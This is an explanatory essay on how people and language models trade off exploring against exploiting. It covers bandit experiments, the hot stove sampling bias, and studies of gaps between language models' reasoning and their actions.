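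Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017), in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, used a version of this task with two slot machines. Each machine paid 1 to 99 points around an average that stayed the same throughout a game, and the two averages differed by 4 to 30 points. For the first four rounds, the experimenters told participants which machine to play. In half the games participants played one machine once and the other three times, and in the rest they played each machine twice. They then made either one or six free choices.

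Krueger and colleagues analyzed only the first free choice, because up to then the experimenters had controlled what each participant saw. Later in a game, people have usually played the better-looking machine more often, so it is hard to tell whether they choose it for its payoff or because they know it well.

In both studies, participants chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices left than when they had one, as the whole-plan view predicts. If they had simply taken the machine they thought better, the number of remaining choices would have made no difference. Optimism about unfamiliar machines wouldn't explain the result either, because an optimist would favor them just as much with one choice left.

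Krueger and colleagues also found a bias of that second kind. In half of their games the machines took points away, and in those games participants leaned more toward the uncertain machine, however many choices remained. The best explanation was that people started out optimistic about losses and pessimistic about gains. Longer games increased the pull of the uncertain machine by about the same amount for gains and losses. The 34 participants analyzed therefore seem to have had both a belief that made uncertain machines look better or worse and a separate tendency to seek information when they could use it.

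People also chose more randomly in longer games. After two plays of each machine, both machines offer the same amount of information, so the one with the higher average so far is best in both rankings. But participants chose the other machine more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. This is some of the clearest evidence that people go against even their whole-plan ranking, and do so more when exploring is more useful.

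People are not necessarily right to choose more randomly when they have time to recover. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, well-designed random choice can come close to the best possible performance in problems of this kind. People may have a general habit of choosing more randomly when they have time to recover, which would help in harder problems but lose points in this one. Or they may just make more mistakes when they have more to think about. Random choice seems to depend on a different process from information-seeking. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, inhibiting an area at the front of the brain with magnetic stimulation reduced information-seeking but left random exploration intact.

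None of these results comes from asking people what they believed. Solopchuk and Dayan, in *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, had a hundred people rate their confidence after the first free choice in the same task. They point out that the rating could be about immediate or total reward. Someone who explores could sincerely report low confidence that the machine will pay more this round but high confidence that playing it was right.

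### Which rule fits human choices

Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, compared people's choices with the rules that learning programs use. Across two experiments, the best fit was a mixture of Thompson sampling and a bonus for uncertainty like the one in upper confidence bounds. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, which reanalyzes data from 44 of Gershman's participants, gives the probability of choosing option A over option B as

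Φ(β × V/T + γ × D).

Here V is A's expected payoff minus B's. D is the person's uncertainty about A minus their uncertainty about B, each measured as a standard deviation. T is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. The function Φ turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to 0.5. The constants β and γ vary from person to person.

When β is 1 and γ is 0, the formula is exactly Thompson sampling. Suppose a diner expects a payoff of 5 from a new restaurant, with a standard deviation of 4, and 6 from a familiar one, with a standard deviation of 3. Then V is −1 and T is 5, so the diner tries the new restaurant with probability Φ(−0.2), or 0.42. If γ is 0.3 instead, the bonus for uncertainty raises this to 0.54. Once the diner has learned enough to cut the standard deviations to 0.8 and 0.6, the probability falls to 0.16 without the bonus and 0.17 with it.

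This fit shows that people's choices respond to uncertainty in two ways. It doesn't show that people draw a hypothesis and briefly believe it, since any process with the same pattern of randomness would fit equally well. Studies of this kind, such as *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, predict choices from what an ideal observer would believe after seeing the same results, rather than from a direct measure of participants' beliefs. If a participant forgets a result and picks the option that then seems best, the model may count the choice as exploration.

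### Avoiding uncertainty when there is most of it

*Human Exploration Strategically Balances Approaching and Avoiding Uncertainty* (Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy, 2024) tested beliefs separately, at the end of each round. Its 194 participants explored a simulated room with four tables and two decks of colored cards on each. They had to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given color. On each trial they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. After a random number of trials, they took a test in which they picked a deck on each table and rated their confidence, earning $0.25 for each correct answer.

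Participants earned nothing while exploring, so they never had to give up a reward to learn. Their test answers and confidence fitted what an ideal observer would have believed after seeing the same cards. Their accuracy was high when that observer would have been nearly certain and no better than chance when it would have been very unsure.

Abir and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a table. A participant could pick the table where they could expect to learn most from the next card, the table they were most uncertain about, or the one where they had seen the fewest cards. Uncertainty predicted choices best. But when participants were very uncertain about both tables on offer, they preferred the one they knew more about. This happened on about 22% of trials. The switch came at a combined uncertainty of 1.28, on a scale where complete ignorance about both tables is 1.39. For someone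 equally unsure about both tables, this means being about two-thirds sure which deck was which on each.

For an ideal learner, avoiding uncertainty is a mistake when there is most to learn, because it slows learning. Yet participants who avoided uncertainty more strongly in these cases did slightly better on the test. They also made these choices faster. Abir and colleagues suggest that people save mental effort by building on what they already know a little about, instead of keeping track of several things they barely know.

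If they are right, the value of information for a person depends on how much that person can remember and process, as well as on what a card would reveal. The best choice for someone with a limited memory could then be one that an ideal learner would not rank first. The evidence for this is suggestive, but it comes from comparing people who explored in different ways. People with better memories might both avoid uncertainty and do well on the test, without one causing the other.

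### How choices shape beliefs

Choices also affect beliefs, since people see only the results of what they try. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) studied the hot stove effect, which they named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They offered the effect as another explanation for why people and organizations seem averse to risk and change, which others usually attribute to character or culture.

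Suppose a restaurant's meals are equally likely to deserve a score of 8 or 2, so the average is 5. Diners rate it by the average of the meals they have had, and they go back for a second meal only if the first was good. Half of them stop after one bad meal and rate the restaurant at 2. A quarter have two good meals and rate it at 8, and a quarter have one of each and rate it at 5. Their average rating is 4.25, but it would have been 5 if everyone had gone back. The average is too low because diners who overrate the restaurant after one meal go back and may correct their rating, but those who underrate it don't go back.

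Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the effect to people who try an option less often instead of giving up on it. If diners return three times after a good first meal and once after a bad one, their ratings average 5.75 when the first meal was good and 3.5 when it was bad. The overall average is about 4.6, which is still too low.

A more careful diner would treat one bad meal as weak evidence. But even learners who update perfectly on every result, and know how their choices affected what they saw, can make systematic errors if they choose options partly for their payoffs. The earlier agent that started at a credence of 0.3 and gave up on the new option after two failures shows how this can happen.

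Imagine a thousand agents in this position, 300 of whom have a good option. A good option fails twice in a row a quarter of the time, so on average 75 of those agents give up and 225 discover that theirs is good. All 700 agents with a bad option also give up. Everyone who gives up has a credence of about 0.10 that their option is good, which is correct on their evidence, since 75 of the 775 had a good one. But the 700 overrate their option slightly and the 75 underrate theirs badly, so the only large errors that remain are underestimates.

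These 75 agents would pass any test of whether they act on their beliefs, because they think the option is probably bad and they avoid it. So an agent's beliefs and choices can agree because its earlier choices kept it from learning anything that would make the two disagree.

The hot stove effect doesn't account for every failure to return to an option that has improved. In an experiment in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, one option got either better or worse over time. People who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option in the second period 44% of the time when the changing option was improving and 67% when it was getting worse. With the results of both options shown, the figures were 52% and 64%. People who saw both results could see the improvement without choosing the option, so something else must explain at least part of the difference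 between the improving and worsening cases.

### A model that works out one choice and makes another

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can compare a model's written conclusions with its actions. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with Gemma 2, a family of Google models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In each game, a model pressed colored buttons for 50 rounds, and each button gave a noisy reward around its own fixed average.

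Without intervention, the models stopped exploring early. In games with ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. After about ten rounds, they rarely tried a new button. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, they tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

To test whether the models knew which button to press, Schmied and colleagues told the largest one to use upper confidence bounds. It had to write down the rule, calculate each button's score and press the button with the highest score. They counted its reasoning as correct if its scores put the right button first, which happened 87% of the time. In those cases, the model still pressed the right button only 21% of the time. It took the greedy action, meaning the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% according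 to the paper's introduction). Schmied and colleagues call this failure to act on correct reasoning the knowing-doing gap.

The one full response printed in the paper suggests a different description. The model gave blue a score of 1.17 and green a score of 1.47, and wrote that the buttons it had never pressed had infinite scores. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. So it acted on its conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted the scores it had given. In cases like this, the gap lies within the model's reasoning as much as between its reasoning and its action. The "right" button is also the one the rule prescribes, which isn't necessarily the one the model would rank highest.

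Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by rewarding reasoning that led to higher payoffs in the games. After training, both lost less from choosing inferior buttons, and the smallest tried 12 percentage points more of the available buttons. Adding a bonus of 1 during training for each button the model had not yet tried in that game raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. They describe training as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the 87% and 58% on the largest model, which they did not train.

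An even simpler change, a rule that made the models press every button once at the start, helped more. With this rule and no training, the largest model did almost as well as the upper-confidence-bound program. The rule worked because the model could choose well among buttons whose results it had seen, but didn't collect those results on its own.

Gemma 2, released in 2024, is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to larger models but didn't test any. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe similar behavior in small models that search scientific papers. A model may correctly work out that the answer is in another section and still repeat the same search, or keep searching when it already has enough evidence. The researchers trained models to draft a plan and then follow it, which made the searches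 more efficient, but they didn't measure how often plans and actions had differed before this training.

### Measuring the gap between belief and action

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's task was to move around a small grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The paper analyzed 200 attempts, which contained 3,194 decisions.

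Okcu and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the model chose, both calculated from estimates of the model's beliefs and values. To estimate its beliefs, they trained small programs called probes to predict from its internal activity where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes gave a probability for each possible situation. To estimate its values, they found the values for each situation that best explained the model's moves.

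For example, suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 to one situation and 0.2 to another, and the moves have these values:

| Move | First situation (0.8) | Second situation (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Best move for each situation | 2 | 3 | 2.2 |

If the model moves right, its gap is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. The bottom row shows what it could expect if it knew which situation it was in. Knowing this would be worth 2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6, which is Howard's value of perfect information.

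Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with those it made when they forced it to answer at once. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, so the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better. Those beliefs also became vaguer, because the probes gave less precise estimates of the model's situation after it had reasoned. This raised the value of perfect information over the same decisions from 0.214 to 0.314.

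Part of the fall may come from the method. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's values separately before and after reasoning. The values estimated before reasoning predicted only 29% of moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The values estimated after reasoning predicted 45%. If the first estimate is poor, it may account for some of the gap before reasoning. Estimating values from behavior can also hide a gap, because a mistake the model makes regularly will look like a preference.

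The experiment also doesn't test exploration. The model saw the whole grid and its own position at every step, so it couldn't learn anything about the layout by moving. The uncertainty in the calculation is about what the probes can read from the model's activity, and the model couldn't have reduced it by trying a different route. A small gap means the model's moves fit its estimated beliefs and values, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are true or that the model would investigate an option it knew little about.

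Okcu and colleagues also followed 1,276 decisions as the model reasoned, stopping it at many points and making it choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. For some of these decisions, they also asked it questions about the grid at each point. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any answer about the current situation changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. Most changes in the preferred move therefore didn't come from gaining or losing a true belief about the grid.

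The text the model had written had a stronger effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or higher. The sentence contained no evidence about the grid, so a model's actions can change greatly without new evidence.

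In three cases the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the wall was there. Its action did not match its reported belief, as also seems to happen when an agent explores. But the move made no progress and could not give the model new information, so the model had none of the reasons that can make an exploratory choice rational.
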